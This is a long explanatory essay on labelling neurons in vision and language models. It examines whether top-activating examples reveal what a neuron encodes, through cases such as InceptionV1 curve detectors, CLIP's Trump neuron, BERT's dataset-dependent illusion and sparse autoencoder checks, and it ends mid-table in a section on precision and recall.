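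But drawings can only reveal responses to shapes that somebody thought of drawing. An unexpected kind of input can only be found among the dataset examples, and a sample of 800 can miss it. Suppose a bin of weak activations contributed 50 images, and a second kind of input caused 2% of the activations in that bin. The chance that none of the 50 images would be of that kind is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the same 2% applied to all of the neuron's roughly 100 million firings, the second kind of input would account for two million of them. And if one or two examples did turn up in the sample, the labeller would have put them under "unrelated", along with any faint curves he had missed.

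Olah and colleagues also examined the weights connecting the neurons. They saw nothing that suggested a second cause of firing, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built artificial curve detectors by hand, based on their understanding of how the network detects curves. These approximated the natural neurons' responses to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

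That is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the neurons detect curves, but weaker evidence that the neurons respond only to curves, because the comparison used only curves. If some of the smaller weights made 3b:379 fire weakly for a particular texture, the artificial version could leave those weights out and still match the neuron on every drawn curve.

The researchers hypothesized that combing might give curve detectors a secondary function, letting them contribute to fur detection in some contexts, since fur has many short lines. They also estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation, and attributed the rest to labelling errors or noisy images that make the neuron misfire. So the evidence is strong that curves are the main cause of firing, including at moderate activations, but the claim that there is no second cause among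 the weakest activations depends much more on the attribution pictures.

### Several methods and months of work

The researchers generally answer doubts about any single experiment by saying that they studied the neuron in many ways. If every method leads to the same conclusion, they argue, they are unlikely to have missed something big. The argument is good to the extent that the methods have different weaknesses. Drawings, for example, avoid the confounding objects found in photographs but cover only the shapes that somebody chose, while a random sample of photographs can contain anything.

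The methods aren't completely independent, though. The same small team designed and interpreted all of them, and already believed that these were curve detectors. Feature visualization and the attribution pictures both rely on optimized images. "Something big" is also an important qualification, because a second kind of input that causes only a few weak activations would not count as big.

The researchers estimated that the curve family would take a week, but they spent months on it. They said they had understood the basics at first glance, so the later work refined their original label and didn't overturn it. That is encouraging for labels based on a quick look, but it is evidence from only one family. The family is also a favourable case, since *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* calls curve detectors probably the best characterized neurons in the network.

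The hand labelling also covered only one of the ten neurons. The researchers expected the same ideas to apply to the other nine, and the rotated images and drawings support this for orientation, but they don't show what causes those neurons' weak activations in photographs.

Repeating the work for neurons in later layers would be even harder, because no description of a dog's head is as short as the two numbers that describe a simple arc. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to generate dog heads seen from different angles, but acknowledge that some of their methods take a lot of effort for such neurons. They think feature visualization and dataset examples together already make quite a strong argument. Whether that is enough for a particular neuron depends on which dataset examples the researchers look at, since the top ten for 3b:379 would not have included any flat or badly angled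 curves if the dataset contained enough good ones.

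## Neurons whose examples change from strong to weak activation

The crops that activate 3b:379 weakly are poorer examples of curves than those that activate it strongly, but they aren't a different kind of input. Other neurons do respond to a different kind of input at moderate activations, and their strongest examples may show no sign of it.

### Three patterns and a test

Below a neuron's strongest examples, a researcher could find any of these:

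- Weaker instances of the labelled concept, such as flat or broken curves for a curve detector.
- Associated concepts, which often accompany the labelled concept in the world but aren't cases of it. A neuron labelled "Christmas" might fire moderately for a roast turkey.
- Unrelated concepts, such as cars for a neuron that fires most strongly for cats.

Only weaker instances of the labelled concept are consistent with premise 3. If the weaker examples show associated concepts, the label is usually too narrow, and a broader one, such as "Christmas and what goes with it", may fit the whole range. Broadening doesn't help if they show unrelated concepts, because a label wide enough for both cats and cars would also cover many things the neuron doesn't respond to.

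Any of these readings can seem convincing once a researcher has seen the examples, so she should test them with predictions made in advance. Suppose a neuron's strongest examples show snow and its moderate ones show dogs. The researcher first collects pictures of dogs without snow. If the neuron barely fires for these, snow in the background probably caused the moderate activations. If it still fires, she tests pictures of other things associated with snow, and compares the neuron's activations for dogs that are closely associated with snow and dogs that aren't.

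| Pattern | Dogs without snow | Mittens and fir trees without snow | Huskies and chihuahuas without snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker instances of snow | Almost no activation | Almost no activation | Almost no activation for either |
| Concepts associated with snow | Moderate activation | Moderate activation | Higher for huskies |
| A separate response to dogs | Moderate activation | Almost no activation | About equal |

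She should also look for a visual cue that snow and dogs share, for example by recolouring the white dogs brown. If the neuron doesn't activate on brown dogs, a better label might be "white, fluffy texture", which would cover both snow and white dogs.

### The Donald Trump neuron in CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. It has one network for images and another for text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the image network and found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model.

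They followed the method of the curve detector study, drawing images evenly from the whole activation range and labelling them without seeing the activations. They had to check millions of images to find enough for the two extremes.

Among about 650 images labelled for the Trump neuron, more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. The neuron responds to caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats as well as photographs, so even at the top of the range the label "Trump" has to cover more than his face.

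The neuron also fires for people who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, but more weakly than for Trump himself. Goh and colleagues searched the web for photographs of 11 people, including Trump, each giving a speech at a microphone, and kept only the clear pictures of each person's face. The median activations followed the researchers' informal intuitions about how closely each person is associated with Trump. Using the same search phrase for everyone was a good control, because differences between the speakers can't be due to the microphone.

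This is close to the test described above, and it makes association the most likely reading, but it doesn't quite rule out weaker instances. The neuron also responds to Trump's slogans, and a photograph of Pence at a rally could show one on the lectern. Covering any writing in the photographs would help to settle this. Ranking the 11 people before measuring the activations would also have given better evidence than comparing the results with intuition.

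Many CLIP neurons seem to fire for things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning fires for breakfast. Goh and colleagues think of such neurons as responding to topics. If the label is "Donald Trump as a topic", Pence is arguably a weaker instance of it rather than just an association, so the choice between the two patterns depends partly on the label. This matters little if readers know which label the researcher means, but someone who takes "Trump neuron" to mean "recognizes Trump" will wrongly expect it not to fire for Pence.

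The same network has neurons with a simpler gradation. One responds to the ending "-ing", and its activation seems to depend roughly on how many letters would have to change to turn the text into "-ing". This is a good example of weaker instances, because a researcher can choose the number of letters as the measure before looking at any activations.

Other neurons are harder to classify. One that Goh and colleagues labelled "mental illness" responds to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and more weakly to sad faces and pictures of drugs. A sad face could be a weak sign of mental illness or only something people associate with it. The researchers thought the neuron represents common negative emotions at low to middle activations, which its strongest examples alone wouldn't have suggested.

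### A change of regime

In most of these neurons the examples change gradually. Goh and colleagues found a sharper change in a neuron for part of Africa, for which they labelled more than 400 images. It fires most strongly for flags, country names and other strong national associations. At medium strength, it seems to respond mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. They called this a regime change, and it was the first clear case among the neurons they had studied closely.

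The suggested explanation is that nearly every picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, through the person's ethnicity, while flags are much rarer but give strong evidence. If so, activation across the whole range measures how strongly an image suggests a certain region, which would make this a case of association. But medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so someone who named the neuron after flags and country names would miss what usually makes it fire. They would also miss its sensitivity to ethnicity, which matters when checking the model for bias.

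Even after this much work, the label doesn't fully fit the neuron. The article calls it an East Africa neuron, but the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

### Snow at the top and dogs lower down

Neuron 136 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, is probably the best-known example of a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated concepts at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided the range from zero to the neuron's maximum activation into eight buckets of equal width and plotted the share of images in each bucket that belonged to each ImageNet category or broader group of categories. Snow and skiing filled the upper buckets, and dogs and similar animals appeared in lower ones. Earlier labelling methods missed the dogs because they look only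 at the strongest activations.

The upper buckets hold very few images. Another neuron in this layer has a reported maximum activation of 7.84, and only 0.01% of images take it above 6.37, which is about five of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. With eight equal-width buckets, the top one would start at 6.86, so it would hold at most about five images, and a single image would shift its percentages by 20 points or more. The lower buckets hold thousands of images, so the dogs in the lower part of neuron 136's range are unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The exact mixture at the top is less certain.

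Oikarinen and Weng concluded that neuron 136 has two distinct roles. The chart is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each image is counted under its ImageNet category and the broader groups containing that category, so a photograph of a husky in snow counts as a dog. The chart also shows activation averaged over all positions in the image, so a small patch of snow could activate the neuron strongly at a few positions and still produce a low average. Some of the dog images may therefore activate the neuron because of the snow in them. Measuring its response to dogs on lawns and sofas would show how many.

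The authors describe another neuron in the layer, 140, as mostly monosemantic, meaning that it represents a single concept. It responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels. One species isn't a weak instance of another, so a label naming the species in the top examples would fail at lower levels, but "bird" would still fit.

Instead of giving each part of the range its own label, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts:

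s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, and s(x) is the predicted activation. With made-up weights of 3 for snow and 1 for dogs, the formula predicts an activation of 3 for a snowy field, 1 for a dog on a lawn and 4 for a dog in the snow. This makes it easier to test the claim that the neuron has two roles, because if only snow mattered, adding a dog to a snowy picture would not change the activation.

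In this layer, the predictions from such formulas had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in the better of two versions, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation, so the formulas are far from complete.

Two years earlier, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used CLIP to label neurons by matching words to at most their 100 strongest images. For some neurons, it also showed images sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with the caveat that its data held few images of each high-level concept. The caveat matters because ImageNet's validation set has only about 50 images per category, or 0.1% of the total. Even a perfect detector for one category would have no correct images left beyond its top 0.1%, and about 450 of the 500 images in its top 1% would show something else.

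So a change in the examples between the top 0.1% and the top 1% isn't enough to show that the neuron responds to a second concept. Showing the activation beside each image helps. If the activation drops to nearly zero where the examples change, the dataset probably has no more images of the concept. If it stays high, the neuron also responds to something else.

### A label for each cluster of activations

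Automated labelling long ignored most of the activation range by design. Network Dissection, introduced in 2017, is the method behind the airplane label described earlier. It keeps only a neuron's highest activations by choosing a threshold τ such that

P(activation ≥ τ) = 0.005

over all positions in all images. It then compares the outlined concepts with the positions above τ only. For a neuron like 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases, the top 0.5% is about one firing in 22. If the activations follow the exponential formula given earlier, τ is about 3.1 times the average positive activation. The label would then say nothing about the other 95% of the neuron's firings.

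La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, replaced this threshold with several ranges. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect all of a neuron's non-zero activations over a dataset in which people have outlined and named the contents of each image.
2. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the activations into five groups of similar values. Each group is a band with a lower and an upper limit.
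3. For each band, mark the positions M where the activation falls inside it.
4. Search for the label whose outlined area S best matches those positions. A label combines up to three concepts with "or", "and" or "and not", as in "street and not sky".

The score for a match, over all images, is Network Dissection's ratio of overlap to combined area:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ S| / Σ |M ∪ S|

An exhaustive search took more than an hour per neuron for a single band. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to less than two minutes by ruling out most candidate labels without computing their exact scores.

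On the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, the average score fell from 0.27 in the lowest band to 0.09 in the highest. These scores don't show by themselves that weak activations are the easiest to label. Many of the labels in the lowest bands were combinations such as "black or blue or grey", and a few of them recurred for different neurons. When the researchers ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations have no learned meaning, it returned the same kind of label for every band.

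This was a good control because the search always returns its best label, even when nothing fits. By this standard, 93% of the 128 neurons examined had no specific concept in the lowest band, compared with 37% in the second band and at most 1% in each of the other three. So another possibility, besides the three patterns, is that a neuron with near-zero activation isn't responding to any identifiable concept.

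At higher activations, some neurons changed in an orderly way. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. La Rosa and colleagues found this pattern quite generally, with broad concepts such as buildings and sky in the lower bands and particular objects in the higher ones. They also found that the weaker activations often lay around the object that caused the stronger ones, which suggests a simpler explanation for some of the broad labels. A position at the edge of an object receives input from both the object and its surroundings. The neuron may fire weakly there because of the partial object, even though the outline that best matches the activation is that of the sky.

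Neuron 368 had no such order. Its labels in different bands included windmill, closet and amusement park. The researchers judged all 128 neurons by hand and found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the activation range, compared with 31% in an earlier study of only the highest activations. They warned that these judgements are subjective.

The jump from 31% to 85% isn't good evidence that weaker activations are more mixed than strong ones, because five labels give a neuron more chances to fail than one does. If each band independently had the 31% chance of failing found in the top band, 84% of neurons (1 − 0.69⁵) would fail in at least one. This comparison is only rough, because a real neuron's bands aren't independent.

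### Values near and below zero

A pre-activation near zero can mean that nothing in the crop affects the neuron, or that strong influences cancel out. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, separated these cases by splitting the attribution from the previous layer into two sums:

pre-activation ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the sum of the contributions that raise the value, and E⁻ is the sum of the sizes of those that lower it. Their difference is zero whether both are 2 or both are 300.

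They tried this on 3b:379. Plain patches of colour had almost no contributions of either sign. Other crops had large contributions of both signs, and many of these showed a curve at the preferred angle in one place and an opposing curve in another. A researcher who sorts crops only by activation would put some of these beside the plain patches, even though they contain the curve the label names. Such a crop is evidence against the claim that curves usually make the neuron fire, but the opposing curve also explains why the neuron didn't fire in this case.

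The relation between a neuron's top examples and the images that push its value furthest below zero seems to depend on the layer. In InceptionV1's first layer, the most inhibiting images look roughly like the top examples with their colours reversed, for instance black above orange instead of orange above black. Hamblin and colleagues found no visible relation between the two sets in late layers. People could learn to predict the most inhibiting images from the top examples in the first layer, but not in the later layers tested.

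This seems to conflict with the Trump neuron, which is in a late layer and whose most negative activations Goh and colleagues found interpretable. The images that produced them showed musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and LGBT symbols. Because it is easy to find an opposite in hindsight, and only four of the labelled images were about Black or gay rights, the researchers also tested the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", chosen without looking at the activations. Most of these images produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero, which is decent evidence that the pattern is real for this neuron. The difference may arise because CLIP learned from captions and InceptionV1 from categories, but nobody has shown this.

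ReLU turns all of these values into zero, so the neuron passes the same value to later layers for a civil rights march as for a blank wall. Hamblin and colleagues argue that inhibition is useful where it cancels excitation that would otherwise make the neuron fire wrongly. They also found that in deeper layers the same images tend to produce both large positive and large negative contributions for many neurons. The network may be storing more concepts than it has neurons, and some inhibition may only reduce the resulting interference. In that case, a crop in which large influences cancel out may reveal little about the neuron.

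### Assigning concepts to ranges in language models

More recent work gives each concept its own activation range from the start. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied language models, including GPT-2 and a small Llama model. They use "neuron" to mean one number in a layer's output, which can be negative. Their concepts are the categories of existing datasets, such as world, sports, business and science/technology for news articles.

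For each neuron and concept, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations on texts about that concept. The concept's range is then

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. The activations for each concept were close enough to normal for this to be reasonable.

Top examples can mislead in a way that doesn't arise with curves. Neuron 1525 in the Llama model is mainly associated with science and technology. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about computer chips. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the lower end mixed it with sports and world news. The clearest examples of the concept were in the middle, so a label based on the upper end could easily have included business.

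Haider and colleagues report limited overlap between the neurons that respond most strongly to different concepts. The overlap was greater among middle-ranked neurons and greatest among the lowest-ranked, and it was also substantial in GPT-2's early layers. Setting only the activations inside the activation ranges to zero affected other concepts less than switching off whole neurons did.

Ranges with "limited overlap" can still leave a lot of ambiguity, because they are wide. Suppose two concepts have means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their ranges would be −2.5 to 2.5 and −0.5 to 4.5, and about 69% of each concept's activations would fall inside the other's range. The ranges stop overlapping only when the means are more than five standard deviations apart. An activation inside a concept's range is therefore compatible with that concept, but often isn't good evidence for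 it.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) gives less support to the idea that a neuron's concepts occupy separate activation ranges. It summarizes earlier findings that the concepts overlap across segments of the activation range, and that the segments become more uniform as activation rises. The second finding fits the usual practice of labelling neurons from their top-activating examples better than neuron 1525 does. The choice of concepts may partly explain the disagreement. Four news categories are very coarse, and two concepts in the same category, such as computer chips and medical research, could overlap completely without affecting the result.

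## When the strongest examples depend on the dataset

Sampling the whole activation range shows how a neuron behaves on one dataset. Premise 4 is that the strongest examples in other datasets would show the same property. The best-known evidence against it comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several text datasets for the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. Sentences from different datasets often suggested different labels for the same neuron.

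The main example is neuron 221. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events with dates, and the top sentences from novels shared a third pattern. Someone who saw only the Quora questions could have labelled the neuron "song meanings" with some confidence, but would have been wrong about what activates it most in the other two datasets.

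Neuron 221 is a different kind of unit from the curve detector 3b:379. BERT's final layer turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the version studied, and a "neuron" here is one position in that list. The numbers can be negative and don't go through a ReLU, so zero doesn't mark the boundary between firing and not firing. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, groups the study with work on feed-forward layers, whose hidden units are closer to InceptionV1's neurons, but the results are about the final embedding.

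### Patterns in neurons, random directions and random sentences

The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself and books. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain what they found. They showed two annotators the ten sentences from one corpus that activated a neuron most strongly, and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern, meaning a single property such as length or similar wording.

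They did the same for random directions. A direction v is a list of 768 weights, and a sentence with embedding x activates it by

v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Neuron 221 is the special case in which v₂₂₁ is 1 and every other weight is 0. A random direction has random weights, so nothing in the network distinguishes it from other directions. As a further control, the annotators looked for patterns in randomly drawn sentences.

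| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Share with a pattern | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The study gives no confidence intervals, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts, assuming the sets are independent.

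The Mechanical Turk study of scene networks didn't establish how often people find a theme when there isn't one. With the random sentences here, people found one in about one set in seven. That is too rare to explain the 80%, so premise 1 holds in most cases, and the top sentences did have something in common. But the same was true of directions that nobody had any reason to care about. A convincing pattern therefore wasn't evidence that the particular neuron was dedicated to it in BERT.

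The rates of 80% and 82% are similar, but they come from so few sets that the true rate for neurons could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for random directions.

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The average would have been close to one if a single label had fitted each neuron in every corpus. It is unclear how many neurons were included in this average. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sentence sets. If each neuron contributed one set per corpus, there were only about six neurons, which is enough to show that the problem exists but too few to estimate how common it is.

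### Why a random direction can look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. One is that the corpora's sentences lie in different regions of the embedding space. A search through Quora therefore covers only one region, and the sentences that activate a direction most strongly there need not resemble those that do in a region of Wikipedia passages.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so each region contains local clusters. The researchers tested this with a locality score, which measures how closely a set of sentences is grouped in the space. If a direction's strongest sentences all come from one small neighbourhood, they will tend to share a subject even if the direction is unrelated to it.

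The geometry is easier to see if the activation of a sentence in cluster k, whose average embedding is μₖ, is split into two parts:

v · x = v · μₖ + v · (x − μₖ)

The first part is the same for the whole cluster, and the second varies from sentence to sentence. Suppose a corpus has 100 clusters of 1,000 sentences each. Along a random direction, the cluster averages have a standard deviation of 3, and the sentences in each cluster have a standard deviation of 1 around their average. If both are normally distributed, the highest cluster average will typically be about 7.5 and the next about 6.4. A sentence needs an activation of about 9.9 to reach the top ten. Around nine sentences in the highest cluster reach it, compared with an average of fewer than one in the next cluster.

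The numbers are invented, but they show how the top ten sentences out of 100,000 can share a subject even when the direction was chosen at random. If the cluster with the highest activations is about songs, the direction looks like a song detector. Another corpus has different clusters, so its top ten will probably suggest something else. We can learn from the pattern that BERT groups sentences about songs together, but we learn very little about the direction.

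The remaining cause is annotator error, since people sometimes see patterns in unrelated sentences. The 14% for random sentences directly measures how often these annotators did so, though the rate could be higher where people expect to find a pattern. Annotators could also describe a real similarity too narrowly, for example by calling ten sentences "questions about songs" when the direction responds to questions in general.

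The researchers checked for outliers, since a few very unusual sentences could have produced the illusion by topping the lists for many different directions. Outliers are not among the causes they settled on. They also wouldn't easily explain why a neuron's strongest sentences so often shared a subject.

### Some directions do carry a concept everywhere

The researchers distinguish concepts that a direction in BERT tracks globally from those that hold only within one dataset or one small neighbourhood. To look for global concepts, they divided sentences into fifths by activation and compared word frequencies across the groups. If a direction tracks a concept globally, words connected with that concept should become steadily more or less common from the lowest fifth to the highest. They found evidence that some directions do behave like this, and they don't conclude that BERT's directions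 are meaningless.

This is better evidence than ten top sentences because it uses all the data, but a trend in word frequency isn't enough to label a neuron. In a pooled dataset, "what" could become more common as activation rises only because the Quora questions activate the neuron more strongly than the novels do. The trend would be much more convincing if it also appeared within the questions alone and within the novels alone.

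In BERT's final embedding, a clear pattern among the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one corpus often did not hold in another, and random directions produced such patterns about as often as neurons did. The study didn't show that every label fails, or that BERT makes no use of these neurons. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) attributes a stronger conclusion to Bolukbasi and colleagues, that none of the concepts found in the datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. Some of those concepts could easily be part of what it encodes, especially since the original study's abstract describes this as "something far more complex", not as something unrelated.

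Other researchers later used the term "interpretability illusion" for an unrelated problem with subspace patching, in which editing one direction in a layer changes the output through a normally dormant pathway.

### Random directions in image networks

The finding about random directions wasn't entirely new. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that maximize a single unit,

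x′ = arg max φ(x) · eᵢ

with those that maximize a random direction,

x′ = arg max φ(x) · v

Here φ(x) is the layer's list of activations for image x, and eᵢ picks out unit i. Szegedy and colleagues searched images that the network hadn't trained on. In a small network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit might share a diagonal stroke, and those for a random direction might share a rounded top. In AlexNet, the top images also looked meaningful for both single units and random directions. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

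The evidence was a few rows of images, with no blind count and no rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Clusters could also explain the digit results, since ten top images can easily look alike when the dataset has only ten digits. The researchers did caution that such an analysis covers a particular part of the input distribution and doesn't explain what happens elsewhere. BERT's neuron 221 illustrates this.

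*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested the same question with a stricter measure. The researchers applied a random rotation Q to a layer of AlexNet, replacing φ(x) with Qφ(x). A rotation can be undone, so the rotated layer keeps exactly the same information. It matched labelled concepts significantly less well than the original layer in both networks tested, whereas it should have matched them just as well if typical directions were as interpretable as single units.

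The two findings are compatible because they rest on different standards. A direction's top images can easily look related even when its strong activations as a whole fit no concept closely. The intermediate view in *Feature Visualization*, that random directions look meaningful less often than single neurons, is broadly consistent with both. However, that view is based on experience rather than a published count, and the authors hand-picked interpretable random directions to display.

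The result for BERT fits this explanation less well, but the intervals in the table are consistent with a moderate advantage for neurons. The type of unit may also matter. AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, which favours aligning concepts with single units during training. BERT's final embedding has no such step, so its coordinates may be no more likely than other directions to align with concepts.

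### What sampling the range can reveal

The BERT comparison looked at a neuron's strongest sentences across datasets, not at its strongest and weaker sentences within one dataset. Yet *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* cites it as the reason for sampling dataset examples from ten intervals of activation. Such sampling is good practice because a neuron's concept can change with its activation, but it doesn't keep the strongest examples from depending on the dataset.

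Sampling the range can reveal only inputs that are in the dataset. Suppose a direction has activations of up to 9 for questions about songs and up to 6 for dated events, and little else activates it. What a researcher finds depends on where she looks:

| Data searched | Strongest examples | Examples from lower in the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quora questions with no dated events | Songs | Songs and weaker activations, but no events |
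| Quora questions with a handful of dated events | Songs | Events only if one happens to be drawn |
| Quora and Wikipedia in equal parts | Songs | Events as well, from about 6 down |
| Wikipedia passages with no questions about songs | Events | Events and weaker activations, but no songs |

Sampling the activation range would reliably correct the label "songs" only in the mixed data. In the first and last rows, only new data would help. The mixed data would also let her label the direction as a whole, because she could see that it responds to both subjects and which one activates it more strongly.

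New data would help less with the ResNet-50 neuron that has snow at the top of its range and dogs lower down. Any large collection of photographs will probably include enough snow to fill the top ten, so the top examples would still show snow if the collection changed.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word. It argues that it may avoid the BERT illusion because it searches the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Each set of strongest prompts came from at least two of these sources. This is a useful check on premise 4, but it doesn't test premise 3, and the paper leaves activations below the top of the range to future work. The paper also acknowledges that one source could still fill the top of the list. Taking the ten strongest examples from each source would avoid that, because sources with weaker activations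 would still be represented.

Adding corpora won't separate songs from questions if every corpus mentions songs only in questions. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict behaviour under controlled changes that keep the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. For neuron 221, that could mean testing it on statements about songs and questions about other subjects. A label that passes this test has much better support than one that only fits another large corpus.

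### The same problem in other networks

No direct replication of the BERT experiment in a newer language model seems to have appeared by 2026, but related studies have tested parts of it. In the closest study of image networks, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on a scene classifier with two sets of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they labelled, 60 received very different labels with the two datasets. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 changed from "tent" to "bus". Some other changes, such as "plant" to "potted plant", only reflect the different names available in each dataset.

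Both labels could be correct if the neurons were polysemantic, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron usually scored below 0.04 for the concept suggested by the other dataset, too low to count as a match in Network Dissection. They report in their supplement that both concepts highly activated only seven of the 69 neurons with different labels.

If the concept is rare in the data used for scoring, this is weaker evidence against polysemanticity than it appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. If dogs fill an average of 4% of the ADE20k pictures they appear in, they cover 0.02% of the dataset's area. Even a perfect dog detector couldn't score above 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, because most of the strongest 0.5% of positions would have to lie outside the dogs. So a low score may mean that the neuron doesn't respond to dogs, or only that the dataset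 contains too few of them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using annotated data similar to the network's training data. This makes sense if the label is meant to describe the network's usual behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the network will respond to unfamiliar images.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the stability of a label as a statistical problem. Their method resamples the dataset many times and labels the neuron again each time, which produces a set of possible concepts instead of a single one. They also derive limits on the error in a label's score. For accuracy, with n images and |C| candidate concepts, every estimated score is within

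√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2.3 percentage points.

But the guarantee assumes that the images are independent samples from the distribution the label is about. For a sample of Quora questions, for instance, it covers chance differences in which questions were sampled, but not a move to Wikipedia, because resampling Quora questions only produces more Quora questions. A label can be extremely stable under resampling and still fail in another corpus.

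The most direct recent parallel in language models is *From Input to Output* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoder features. It compares the stored examples on Neuronpedia, a website that displays them, with the results of inserting candidate words and word fragments into short templates. For feature 1830 in layer 18, the 45 stored examples mostly showed the English word "the". A scan of the full vocabulary found 22 words or fragments that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the stored examples. These and related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location in several languages. In another case, the strongest result was the programming keyword "endforeach", also missing from the stored examples.

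These individual cases show that stored examples can leave out inputs that clearly activate a feature, but not how often this happens. The new label is also still a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges for such discoveries. It is also unclear which illusion is at work. The missing words may have been absent from the text that was searched, or present with weaker activations that the website didn't store. Searching the original text for the 22 words would distinguish these possibilities.

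*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a small chat model, one on text from the Pile and the other on chat data. The training data affected which features the autoencoders found. The directions themselves changed, whereas neuron 221 kept the same direction while its top examples changed. A label that fails for the second autoencoder may therefore describe a feature that the second autoencoder doesn't have.

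*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar to the random-direction result when it compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay near their random starting values. A language model described each feature, and the score measured how accurately these descriptions identified activating examples in a test set. One near-random version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Because the descriptions had to predict new examples, the result can't be due only to people imagining patterns. Like the BERT experiment, it suggests that a good description is weak evidence that training found a special direction.

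Not every measure has this weakness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs of birds and everyday scenes in which people had marked the concepts. Its measures of how well features match those concepts dropped sharply when the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. Another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different data and randomized different things. They suggest that a label's score means little without the same score for random directions.

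## Whether the concept predicts the firing: precision and recall

A label can fit a neuron's strongest examples in every dataset tried and still be a poor predictor of when the neuron fires. Checking top examples tests whether the concept is present when the neuron fires strongly, while Premise 5 is about whether the neuron fires when the concept is present.

Either way, the researcher has to choose a threshold t above which the neuron counts as firing. For a concept c,

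precision(t) = (inputs above t that contain c) / (all inputs above t)

recall(t) = (inputs above t that contain c) / (all inputs that contain c)

Raising the activation threshold t never increases recall and usually increases precision. Both measure correlation, so neither shows that the concept c causes the neuron to fire.

A display of the ten top examples sets the threshold t just below the tenth-highest activation in the dataset. If nine of the ten contain the concept c, precision at that extreme threshold is 90%. Recall can't be calculated from the display, because most inputs containing c are probably not in it. If the dataset has 1,000 such inputs, the ten examples include at most 1% of them.

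### One neuron at two thresholds

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 crops, of which 1,000 contain the concept. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Crops above it | Of these, with the concept | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
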